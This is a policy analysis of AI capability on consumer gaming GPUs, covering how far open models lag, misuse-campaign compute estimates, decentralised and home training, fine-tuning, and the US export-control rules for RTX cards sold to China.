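Developers can train a model on the questions in a public benchmark, or on close imitations of them. This is harder with private benchmarks, whose questions are not available for download. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open-weight models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. It suggests that the lag on real work may be longer still, because closed developers have more customers to learn from and care less about benchmark scores.

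Epoch AI mentions the same problem with its May estimate, and adds that companies don't always release their best closed models, so comparing released models can make the frontier look less advanced than it is. Practical experience also points to a longer lag. Cloutier and colleagues found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 might outscore Claude Fable 5 on their chosen benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, which they attribute partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

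*How far behind are open models?* gives several reasons why private benchmarks may overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faulty settings can lower the scores without anyone noticing. Closed models' scores may also be too high on two of these benchmarks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, and ARC-AGI's questions pass through closed developers' own systems during testing.

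The objections probably explain some of the difference, but not all of it. The three other private benchmarks with the clearest test procedures, SimpleBench, WeirdML and METR Time Horizons, don't share the problems of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, though faulty hosting could still affect them. If the lag on private benchmarks is 1.8 times the lag on public ones, as the midpoints suggest, Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months on question tests for models that run on one card becomes 11 to 13 months. That is close to both the LM Arena figure and the estimate for Qwen 3.5 Flash. A lag of about a year is therefore a reasonable working estimate for models that run on one gaming card, with six months as the low estimate and 14 months or more as the high one.

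On that basis, the best one-card models of December 2026 should be about as capable as the frontier was in late 2025. A model that is a year behind may be good enough for one job and useless for another, so an assessment should test the model on the job in question as well as estimate its lag. One programmer who commented on the forum post sometimes chose the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6 over Claude Opus 4.6 because the smaller model needed close supervision, which kept the programmer familiar with the code.

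### What "Small models, big threats" simulated

Puri (2026) argues in *Small models, big threats* that rules aimed at large models leave a gap, because small ones are becoming capable enough to do harm. Puri, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, analysed scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models from the public leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. He found that the model size needed to average 35% on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year.

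An average of 35% is a modest standard, since the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. The data behind the trend are also older than the paper's January 2026 date suggests. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the paper's "past year" is roughly 2024.

Puri also compares the prices of GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. In early 2023 OpenAI charged $120 for a million output tokens from GPT-4. GPT-4.1, released two years later, cost about a fifteenth as much, a fall of almost fourfold a year. Puri treats the two models as comparable, but GPT-4.1 scores higher on Epoch AI's index, at 137.6 against 121.8 and 126.0 for the two 2023 versions of GPT-4. The price of GPT-4's level of ability has therefore fallen further than the comparison suggests.

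The simulation estimates how much computing power a harmful campaign would need. Puri chose four kinds, each modelled on a real case: deceptive emails to a company's staff, automated political posts, phone fraud with cloned voices, and fake intimate images. He ran small text, speech and image models on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and measured the arithmetic and memory traffic for each piece of content. He then randomly varied the campaign and model sizes, and widened the resulting ranges tenfold in each direction to cover what he had left out.

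Most of the estimated ranges fell within the computing power of one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, the chip in some of Apple's desktop computers. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimates. A calculation for text supports this. The largest version of the political campaign has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. An RTX 3090 generating 44 tokens per second would finish in under three days, and the simulated campaign lasts at least 15 days.

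The simulation can't show that such a campaign would succeed. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are good enough, which he acknowledges is "not totally proven". Some experiments on people partly support this assumption. In one that Puri cites, a model with 7 billion weights was more politically persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models. Puri also assumed that the sender of the deceptive emails already controls company email accounts, which may be the hardest step. Together, the simulation and experiments are good evidence that computing power would not be the main obstacle to these campaigns, but they give little indication of how much harm the campaigns would do.

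Puri next argues that governments couldn't solve the problem by lowering their limits on computing power, because ordinary work needs more of it than the campaigns do. This is true of some of his examples, such as predicting the structures of 559 proteins, which he estimates takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP. It appears not to be true of email filtering. At two FLOP per weight per token, even the smallest version of the political campaign takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, at least ten times his figure for a day of filtering at a 1,000-person company. But his conclusion doesn't depend on every example, because a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would still stop a great deal of legitimate research.

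### One copy and many copies

Limits on computing power might still prevent harmful campaigns from growing. Puri answers that a campaign's size doesn't always determine its harm, though he accepts that it does for some threats, such as mass surveillance. Whether this objection succeeds therefore depends on how many copies of a model someone needs to run.

Data-centre chips serve many users at once, while a 24-gigabyte gaming card running Muse Glimmer has room for only about four full-length conversations.

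In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues that open weights may come to matter less because developers increasingly improve results by having a model do more computing for each request, for instance by reasoning at length before it answers. If a new ability requires 100 times as much computing per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Someone who downloads or steals the weights saves the cost of training but still has to pay for all that computing, so the weights alone are worth less to both ordinary users and anyone planning harm.

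Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few results. They can use an enormous amount of computing on one important task, which may bring weaker models up to the level the task requires. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much computing per task. He adds that current methods often reach a point where more computing brings no improvement.

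Recent results support the first part of the argument. Lyptus Research measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on cyber tasks, meaning the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes about half the time. According to The Decoder, the horizon was 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, so using five times as many tokens more than tripled it.

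The argument weakens over time as the price of a given ability falls. Epoch AI finds that the price of running models at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly. A task that needs 100 times as much computing as a user can afford becomes affordable in about two years at the slowest of these rates and about eight months at the fastest.

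Some of that fall comes from better data-centre chips and from serving more users at once, which does not help people running models at home. Smaller models do help them. If models kept shrinking at Puri's rate of tenfold a year, that would also cancel a hundredfold cost in two years. But newer models use more tokens. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the average length of reasoning models' outputs was growing fivefold a year, so the newest abilities may remain expensive even as last year's become cheap.

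Ord's argument also depends on what developers use the extra computing for. Through distillation, they can use a model's long, compute-heavy reasoning to train another model to give similar answers directly. The improvement is then in the weights, and anyone who downloads them gets it. Ord treats this as a separate scenario with different consequences. Epoch AI already names distillation as one reason why models that run on one card have kept up with the frontier. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for the newest abilities and for people who want many copies, and weakest for a single user who can wait a year or two.

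### How fast data-centre capacity is growing

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The memory of desktop gaming cards grows only about 8% a year in the middle scenario to 2030. If agent capacity at home also grew 8% a year, its ratio to data-centre capacity would fall to about a quarter of its present level within a year. Better models would help both, so they wouldn't change this comparison much.

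Data-centre capacity may still be scarce. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage could keep hosted models expensive, but it wouldn't slow a card that someone already owns, so a few users could find running a model at home more attractive.

Stewart reports an upper-bound estimate from Epoch AI that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. If every owner took part, the 36 million desktop cards with at least 16 gigabytes of memory could run one agent each, or about 2% of that number.

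### One card against a long agent task

The worked example below uses Lyptus Research's budgets of 2 million and 10 million tokens. It multiplies the writing speeds measured on two gaming cards by the 86,400 seconds in a day, and at first assumes that the model has to write every token in the budget.

| Card and model | Writing speed | Tokens per day | Time for 2 million | Time for 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
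| RTX 3090, dense, 27 billion weights | 44 tokens/s | 3.8 million | 13 hours | 2.6 days |
| RTX 3090, mixture-of-experts, 35 billion | 112 tokens/s | 9.7 million | 5 hours | 25 hours |
| RTX 5090, Muse Glimmer | 75 tokens/s | 6.5 million | 7 hours | 37 hours |
| RTX 5090, Muse Glimmer with speculative decoding | 233 tokens/s | 20 million | 2.4 hours | 12 hours |

These times are probably too long, because agents mostly read. They keep rereading their instructions, their earlier steps and the files they are working on, and the computer can keep most of this in its cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test of coding agents in which more than 95% of the input comes from the cache.

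If 5% of a 10-million-token budget is output and 95% of the input is cached, the model writes 500,000 tokens and reads 475,000 uncached ones. The RTX 3090 with the dense model takes 3.2 hours to write the output and 5 minutes to read the uncached input. With no caching, the reading would take 1.7 hours and the whole task about 5 hours. One card could finish a 10-million-token task in between three hours and three days.

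A local model that used as many tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex would not match its results, because it could still fail at the task. GPT-5.3 Codex came out in February 2026. If models that run on one gaming card lag by 10 to 14 months, such a card would run a comparable model between December 2026 and April 2027. Agent work can also involve texts of up to a million tokens, but Muse Glimmer officially supports 131,072, so a home agent may have to summarise its earlier work and lose some detail.

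A group completing 10,000 such tasks a day would need about 1,400 RTX 3090s running nonstop if each task took 3.3 hours. It would need about 26,000 if the model had to write all 10 million tokens for each task.

The same work would be a small job for a hosting company. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for other businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The group's 10,000 tasks, at 10 million tokens each, would take up a quarter of one percent of that. All 5 million desktop cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, each writing 44 tokens per second around the clock, would produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. Fireworks's total presumably includes tokens that its models only read, which would make its lead look larger than it is.

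## Checking whether consumer chips could train a frontier model

On paper, the world's gaming cards have enough arithmetic speed to train a frontier model. The simplest check is a single division:

Card-years needed = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per card × seconds in a year)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that some laws use as a threshold, would take 3.3 × 10¹² card-seconds, or about 106,000 card-years, on cards that each sustain 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. A million such cards would finish it in 39 days. That speed is reasonable for an ordinary recent card. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a training run over the internet, and their figures imply that its better cards sustained about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

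The largest training runs of 2026 are about ten times bigger. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) gives nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the forum estimate for Claude Mythos in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* is 1.3 × 10²⁷. The last column of the table uses the 5 million desktop cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory.

| Training run | Card-years | Time on 1 million cards | Time on 5 million cards |
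|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 106,000 | 39 days | 8 days |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 528,000 | 193 days | 39 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, about 10²⁷ | 1.06 million | 386 days | 77 days |
| Forum estimate, 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.37 million | 502 days | 100 days |

In practice, the owners of the best gaming cards couldn't train GPT-6 Astra in the eleven weeks this arithmetic gives, because the calculation treats training as a set of separate jobs that each card can do alone.

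### Links, memory and dropouts

During training, all the chips have to combine their results before each new step. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they normally update each other several times a second.

Avraham and colleagues report that data centre links carry hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) per second, which is thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the effect on training a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights. Each update would require sending and receiving a 32-bit number for every weight, which takes about eight days on a home connection. Training takes about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone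 would take about 5,000 years.

Memory is the next obstacle. A common way of training stores four 32-bit numbers per weight: the weight itself, the proposed change and two running averages that steady the updates. These take 16 bytes per weight, while running a model at 4 bits takes about 0.6. A 24-gigabyte card that can run a dense model of 30 billion weights can therefore train one of at most 1.5 billion. One training copy of DeepSeek V3 would fill about 450 such cards before they stored any intermediate results.

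Machines also drop out. Avraham and colleagues cite the training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, even though one company owned and maintained every chip. In their own run, about 61 outside machines were connected at any time and machines left 607 times over five weeks, so the average machine stayed for three or four days. At that rate, about three out of a million home cards would leave every second. In ordinary training, each departure would stop all the other cards until the system recovered.

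### Training with less communication

One of several ways researchers have found to cut the traffic is to synchronise less often. In a method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, each participant keeps a full copy of the model, makes many updates alone, and then combines its total change with everyone else's. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo lost only a little quality with as many as 500 updates between exchanges.

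Participants can also send less each time by rounding the numbers to a few bits and leaving out the smallest ones. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that combined both savings. Each participant made 30 updates alone, which took 20 minutes, and then published a summary of the change. The summary kept the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each participant also stored what it had left out and added most of it to the next summary, so that small changes weren't lost for good.

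This shrinks an exchange from 288 gigabytes to about 2, a factor of 146. Exchanging once every 30 updates brings the total reduction to a factor of about 4,400. In the DeepSeek V3 example, that would cut 5,000 years of communication to a little over one year, but only if the volume didn't grow with the number of participants. In Covenant-72B it does grow, because each participant downloads every other participant's summary.

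The reported speeds also seem inconsistent with the size of those downloads. Lidin and colleagues give 70 seconds of communication per round, with up to 20 participants and downloads of at most 500 megabits per second. The other 19 participants' summaries total about 37 gigabytes, which would take ten minutes to download at that speed. The figures would fit if the limit were 500 mega*bytes* per second, which is eight times as fast. This discrepancy needs resolving before the run can serve as evidence about home connections.

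Covenant-72B's method still requires each participant to hold the whole model, so a single gaming card can't be a participant when the model is large. Agora, a system from Pluralis Research, divides the model's layers among the cards, which must then pass intermediate results to one another for every piece of text. In the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, one result would be 671 megabits uncompressed and take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second, while the card needs only about 0.3 seconds for the arithmetic. Pluralis designed the model so that these results contain a hundredth as many numbers, which cuts the transfer to about 0.03 seconds plus the network's delay.

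Larger models are easier to train on consumer chips in one respect. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that crosses between cards but quadruples the arithmetic each card does, so communication takes a smaller share of the time. But a larger model also needs more cards in the chain, and each extra card adds delay and another point of failure.

The methods also waste some of the computation. Epoch AI reports that going from one DiLoCo participant to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern held up to 10,000 participants, matching a data centre's result would take about six times the FLOP. If a million cards formed 10,000 groups of 100, each holding one copy of the model, a run equivalent to 10²⁷ FLOP would then take more than six years instead of 386 days. Nobody has tested the method at that scale, so the factor of six is a rough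 estimate.

### The largest runs over the internet

Volunteers have trained models on consumer hardware for years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early run in which a community took 22 days to do training that would have taken one server with eight V100 chips more than three months. The largest runs since then have been much bigger, but the hardware has also changed.

The table's estimate of the computation for Covenant-72B is based on six FLOP per weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the changes to the weights. The other figures come from Epoch AI and from Avraham and colleagues.

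| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware | GPT-6 Astra's run is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 112 H100s | about 17,000 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200s | about 2,100 times |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | gaming, workstation and some data-centre cards | about 32,000 times |

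Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind when they published it in March 2026, though a bigger one may have finished since. Covenant-72B ran entirely on data-centre chips. Of the three runs, only Pluralis-8B, the smallest, relied mainly on consumer cards. It was trained between 14 May and 23 June 2026.

Even Pluralis-8B is weak evidence about home computers. Of the 330 outside machines that took part, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090. The others had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. By late June, only about 40% of the connected machines had one of the two gaming cards. Many of these cards were probably in servers, since the median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, far more than a gaming PC or the 80-gigabyte minimum Pluralis set. Pluralis also supplied 44 machines of its own, including all those that handled the first and last stages of the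 model.

Avraham and colleagues set out to match ordinary training, not to build a leading model, and by that standard the run worked. It produced 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a conventional H100 cluster, and the model's prediction error ended close to that of a reference run done in one place. The team chose not to speed up the slowest stage by adding machines, because more copies of it would have drifted further apart. Scaling up will therefore take more than recruiting additional volunteers.

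Covenant-72B is the better guide to quality. It scored 67.1% on a broad knowledge test, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. That puts it about three years behind the frontier. A single gaming card can run downloaded models that are about a year behind, so its owner gets a much better model by downloading one than by helping to train one.

### Could internet training catch up?

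Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet training would catch up about five and a half years after December 2025. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but doubts that developers can gather enough computing power for it this decade.

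Past volunteer projects support that doubt. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing effort so far, has people lend their computers to simulate proteins. It peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and at that speed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 13 years. Pluralis-8B drew far less interest, with requests to join from only 612 distinct internet addresses, of which 208 got in.

Payment could attract more participants. Epoch AI points to Bitcoin, whose participants own about $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a data centre capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP run. But Bitcoin is a poor guide to how many gaming cards payment would attract, because people who compute for money buy whatever hardware earns the most per dollar. Bitcoin miners moved to specialised chips long ago, and Covenant-72B, which rewarded participants through a blockchain, was trained on servers full of B200s. If training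 over the internet reaches the frontier, it will probably do so by pooling small data centres.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across several of their own sites from communities that train over the internet. A company's sites are few and large enough for regulators to find, but a network of small, independently owned servers would be harder to monitor, whether or not it contained any gaming cards.

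### Cards gathered in one building

A buyer who puts gaming cards in one building avoids most of these problems. The cards can communicate over a fast local network and stay switched on under one owner's control. They still have little memory, and the links between them are slow because Nvidia dropped the direct connector from its gaming cards after the RTX 3090 generation.

The most thorough study of this case is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It uses simulations, a review of the technical literature and interviews with experts in distributed computing to examine how many high-end gaming cards Chinese organisations could collect by 2035 and what they could train with them. When it was published, news reports had already described Chinese workshops refitting gaming cards for data centres by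 adding memory or changing their shape, and resellers stockpiling the cards.

IAPS modelled three scenarios. In the baseline, the buyer imports cards legally and slowly enough to avoid provoking tighter controls. IAPS thought this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely worked and policy on gaming cards didn't change. In the massive-investment scenario, the buyer spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS called this implausible because the US government would react, and used it as an upper bound. In the improved-enforcement scenario, legal access shrinks and the buyer has to get some cards through smuggling.

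A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years, though better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. But in training large models, data-centre chips would be about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. IAPS concluded that such an effort could use its stockpile to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with the computing power IAPS then expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, but that it would not keep pace with the frontier.

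The arithmetic supports the claim about GPT-4. Bhatia gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for that model, which 100,000 cards at 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second would complete in 81 days. A million cards would need 386 days to complete GPT-6 Astra's 10²⁷ operations, or 165 days at the higher speed in the Pluralis run. The model would be well behind the frontier by the time it was finished. A million RTX 4090s at their rated 450 watts would draw 450 megawatts, more than three times the average power draw of Grok 4's training. Such a load is hard to hide, but a project with government support would not need to hide it.

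Five of the study's eleven recommendations are for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs the export controls.

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| BIS | Keep the legal distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, and look for a technical definition to replace it |
| BIS | Monitor where gaming cards go and whether buyers use them for large AI workloads |
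| BIS | Refuse licence exceptions for sales to organisations on US restricted lists and their close associates |
| BIS | Refuse licence exceptions for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads |
| BIS | Require exporters to check their customers carefully as a condition of licence exceptions |
| Congress and other policymakers | Make clear that BIS can and must restrict gaming cards if it finds a security risk |
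| Congress and other policymakers | Approve the increase in BIS's budget from $191 million to $223 million |
| Chip makers | Void the warranty on gaming cards used in data centres |
| Chip makers | Refuse support and software updates to suspected users of such cards |
| Chip makers | Avoid sales to distributors where the cards may well end up in data centres |
| Chip makers | Design gaming cards to differ more clearly from data-centre chips |

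The first recommendation responds to the concern that chip designers can adjust a product until it falls just outside any technical limit. IAPS knew of no definition that would prevent this. The warranty and support measures look weakest, because a workshop that replaces a card's memory has already voided the warranty.

### What has changed since the study

Frontier training runs have changed the most since the IAPS study. It compared its stockpile with runs on tens of thousands of data-centre chips, but GPT-6 Astra took nearly 50 times as much computation to train as GPT-4. GPT-5, the study's benchmark for the near future, came out in August 2025 and is no longer a leading model.

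IAPS also assumed that China would make many AI chips of its own, and expected the gaming cards to amount to at most a fifth of that domestic supply. It said demand for gaming cards would depend largely on these alternatives. Those alternatives still look limited. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or about 105,000 H100-equivalents. At three gaming cards per data-centre chip, about 315,000 cards would match it on paper. If domestic production has fallen short of the IAPS forecast, a stockpile of gaming cards would add more to China's capacity than the study's comparison suggests.

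A buyer who can get smuggled data-centre chips has little reason to settle for gaming cards. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. At the same ratio, that equals about 2 million gaming cards, which is already within the range that IAPS thought a stockpiler might reach in ten years. Stewart reports that trade data suggest $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia alone.

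The supply of suitable cards has also tightened. Only about 0.7 million desktop cards with 32 gigabytes of memory are in use worldwide, and the memory shortage has delayed Nvidia's next generation of gaming cards until at least 2028. Data-centre chips keep improving, so their speed advantage over consumer cards may well reach fivefold before 2035.

### Fine-tuning as the exception

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so it avoids nearly all the computation of training one. Lidin and colleagues pre-trained Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens, then used 14.8 billion tokens, or 1.3% as many, to fine-tune it for conversation. Many fine-tuning jobs are far smaller. For a model with 8 billion weights, one pass through 10 million tokens, about 75 novels' worth of text, takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A card running at 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second does that in about four and a half hours.

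A consumer chip can also have enough memory to fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights. Adjusting all the weights in the usual way would take 128 gigabytes, but common methods leave them unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, which takes only somewhat more memory than running the model. A single owner can do this without a fast connection, other participants or an unusually high electricity bill.

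People fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, such as teaching them a company's writing style or the vocabulary of a medical speciality, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the developer deliberately trained into the model. A control based on the number of chips doesn't distinguish between these uses and hardly affects either. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about chips designed to enforce rules. Someone would have to compromise many chips to break rules on developing new models, but only a few to break rules on fine-tuning.

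Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the better answers, needs much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. But much of that computation goes to generating text, which separate machines can do without constant contact. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated answers over the internet to improve a 32-billion-weight model. The machines that generated answers supplied four times as much computing power as those that updated the weights. Gaming cards could do much of this work if someone else has already trained the original model and published its weights.

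## Export controls on gaming cards

Since November 2023, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful gaming cards to China. These restrictions are the best available test of hardware controls on consumer chips, because no other such control has a comparable track record. They affect a buyer who wants thousands of cards differently from someone who wants to run a downloaded model on one.

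### How the rule classifies a chip

The limits come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised a first set of rules from October 2022. They use two figures that an exporter can work out from a chip's specifications:

Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

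If a chip can work with numbers of several sizes, the highest result counts. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* explains that the calculation leaves out sparsity, a technique that speeds up arithmetic by skipping zeros. Nvidia often includes sparsity in its advertised figures, so anyone starting from those has to remove its effect. The density figure catches small chips that score low individually but are powerful when many are combined.

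| Type of chip | Limits | Export to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| For data centres, upper class | TPP of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 | licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| For data centres, lower class | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |
| Not designed or marketed for data centres | TPP of 4,800 or more, at any density | advance notice to BIS |

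The advance-notice route is a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, it covers every controlled chip except data-centre chips in the upper class, so a top gaming card is not strictly banned from China. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* allows only one end user per notice and no distributors as parties, so an exporter could use the exception to supply a named company but not to stock shops.

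### One card on each side of the limit

The RTX 4090 has 512 tensor cores, the parts of the chip that do AI arithmetic. Each does 256 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the chip runs at 2.52 billion cycles a second. Multiplying the three gives 330 trillion operations a second, and multiplying that by 16 bits gives a TPP of 5,285. That is above 4,800, so exporting the card requires a notice or a licence.

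Nvidia designed the RTX 4090D for China with 456 tensor cores and the same clock speed as the RTX 4090. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,707, and because Nvidia sells it as a gaming card, it needs neither an export license nor advance notice to the US government. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* lists the same TPP.

The 4090D's exemption depends on how Nvidia markets it. The chip measures about 609 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 7.7. That would put it in the upper data-centre class, where BIS presumes refusal, if Nvidia sold it for servers. BIS asks for a data sheet or other document showing how the maker designed and marketed the product, because it has no physical test for this distinction.

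The 4090D is also only just under the limit, since raising its clock speed by 2%, to 2.57 billion cycles a second, would take it past 4,800. Nvidia didn't lock the clock, and according to Tom's Hardware, owners could push the card to the RTX 4090's level.

The scores for the other chips below come from the same calculation, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Bandwidth | Export to China |
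|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 2,277 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | below the limit |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | notice or licence |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | below the limit |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | notice or licence |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | below the TPP limit |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s | below the limit |
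| H200 (data centre) | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | licence, reviewed case by case since January 2026 |

### From the RTX 4090 to the 5090D V2

BIS gave exporters about a month's notice of the 2023 rule. Companies had asked for longer, but the agency said that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. The RTX 4090 had been on sale for a year by then, and the cards China had bought stayed in use.

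Nvidia launched the 4090D at the end of 2023 and the 5090D in January 2025. Both do AI arithmetic more slowly than the cards they replaced but have the same memory and bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia had made for China. The new rules reportedly included a memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second, which the 5090D exceeds. Nvidia released the 5090D V2 that August, with a quarter less memory and a bandwidth just under that limit.

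Воробьев (2026), in *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, found the RTX 5090D v2 about 5% slower than the RTX 5090 in games, and only at high resolutions. He concluded that the restrictions matter mainly for work with modern AI models.

News reports in May 2026 said that China had itself banned the V2. In June, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that Colorful, a Chinese card maker launching a new model of the card, denied this. Воробьев reviewed another company's version in August. A complete ban on sales therefore looks unlikely, though the government may have restricted imports or discouraged some buyers.

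GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) reports that China's internet regulator had called some American graphics products a security risk and asked whether they contained backdoors. China also restricted imports of the H20 after the United States lifted its own restrictions on that chip in July 2025. A fall in sales of American cards in China can therefore come from either government's policy, and an analyst shouldn't credit all of it to US controls.

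### The rules in force in December 2026

Two rules from 2026 changed the treatment of data-centre chips, but the 4,800 limit for gaming cards still applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications to export chips from the United States to China or Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 as an example. Memory bandwidth affects how fast a chip runs models, and the 4,800 limit does not include it.

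The conditions require that the product already be on sale in the United States and that shipments to China and Macau not exceed half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. BIS still presumes refusal for all other applications, including those to ship the same chips to China from a third country.

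An RTX 5090 is well below both new limits, so it could qualify for the same review, but the conditions suit data centres rather than shops. Manufacturers would also have to send most gaming cards to the United States first, because they assemble them in Asia.

The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it wasn't allowed to import. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein.

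An exporter now needs a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million across linked sites, which equals about 760 H200s or 2,270 RTX 4090s. The rule would apparently not cover a centre filled with RTX 4090Ds, since those cards are not controlled chips.

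The November rule also requires licences for controlled chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had never enforced. The NAC exception is older than that scheme and should survive its repeal. But the November rule amends the same part of the regulations, so exporters would need to check the amended text before relying on NAC.

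### Evidence from the black market

Restricted chips are sold legally in China. GamersNexus interviewed middlemen, users and repairers there in 2025 and found shops that salvage parts from dead boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand.

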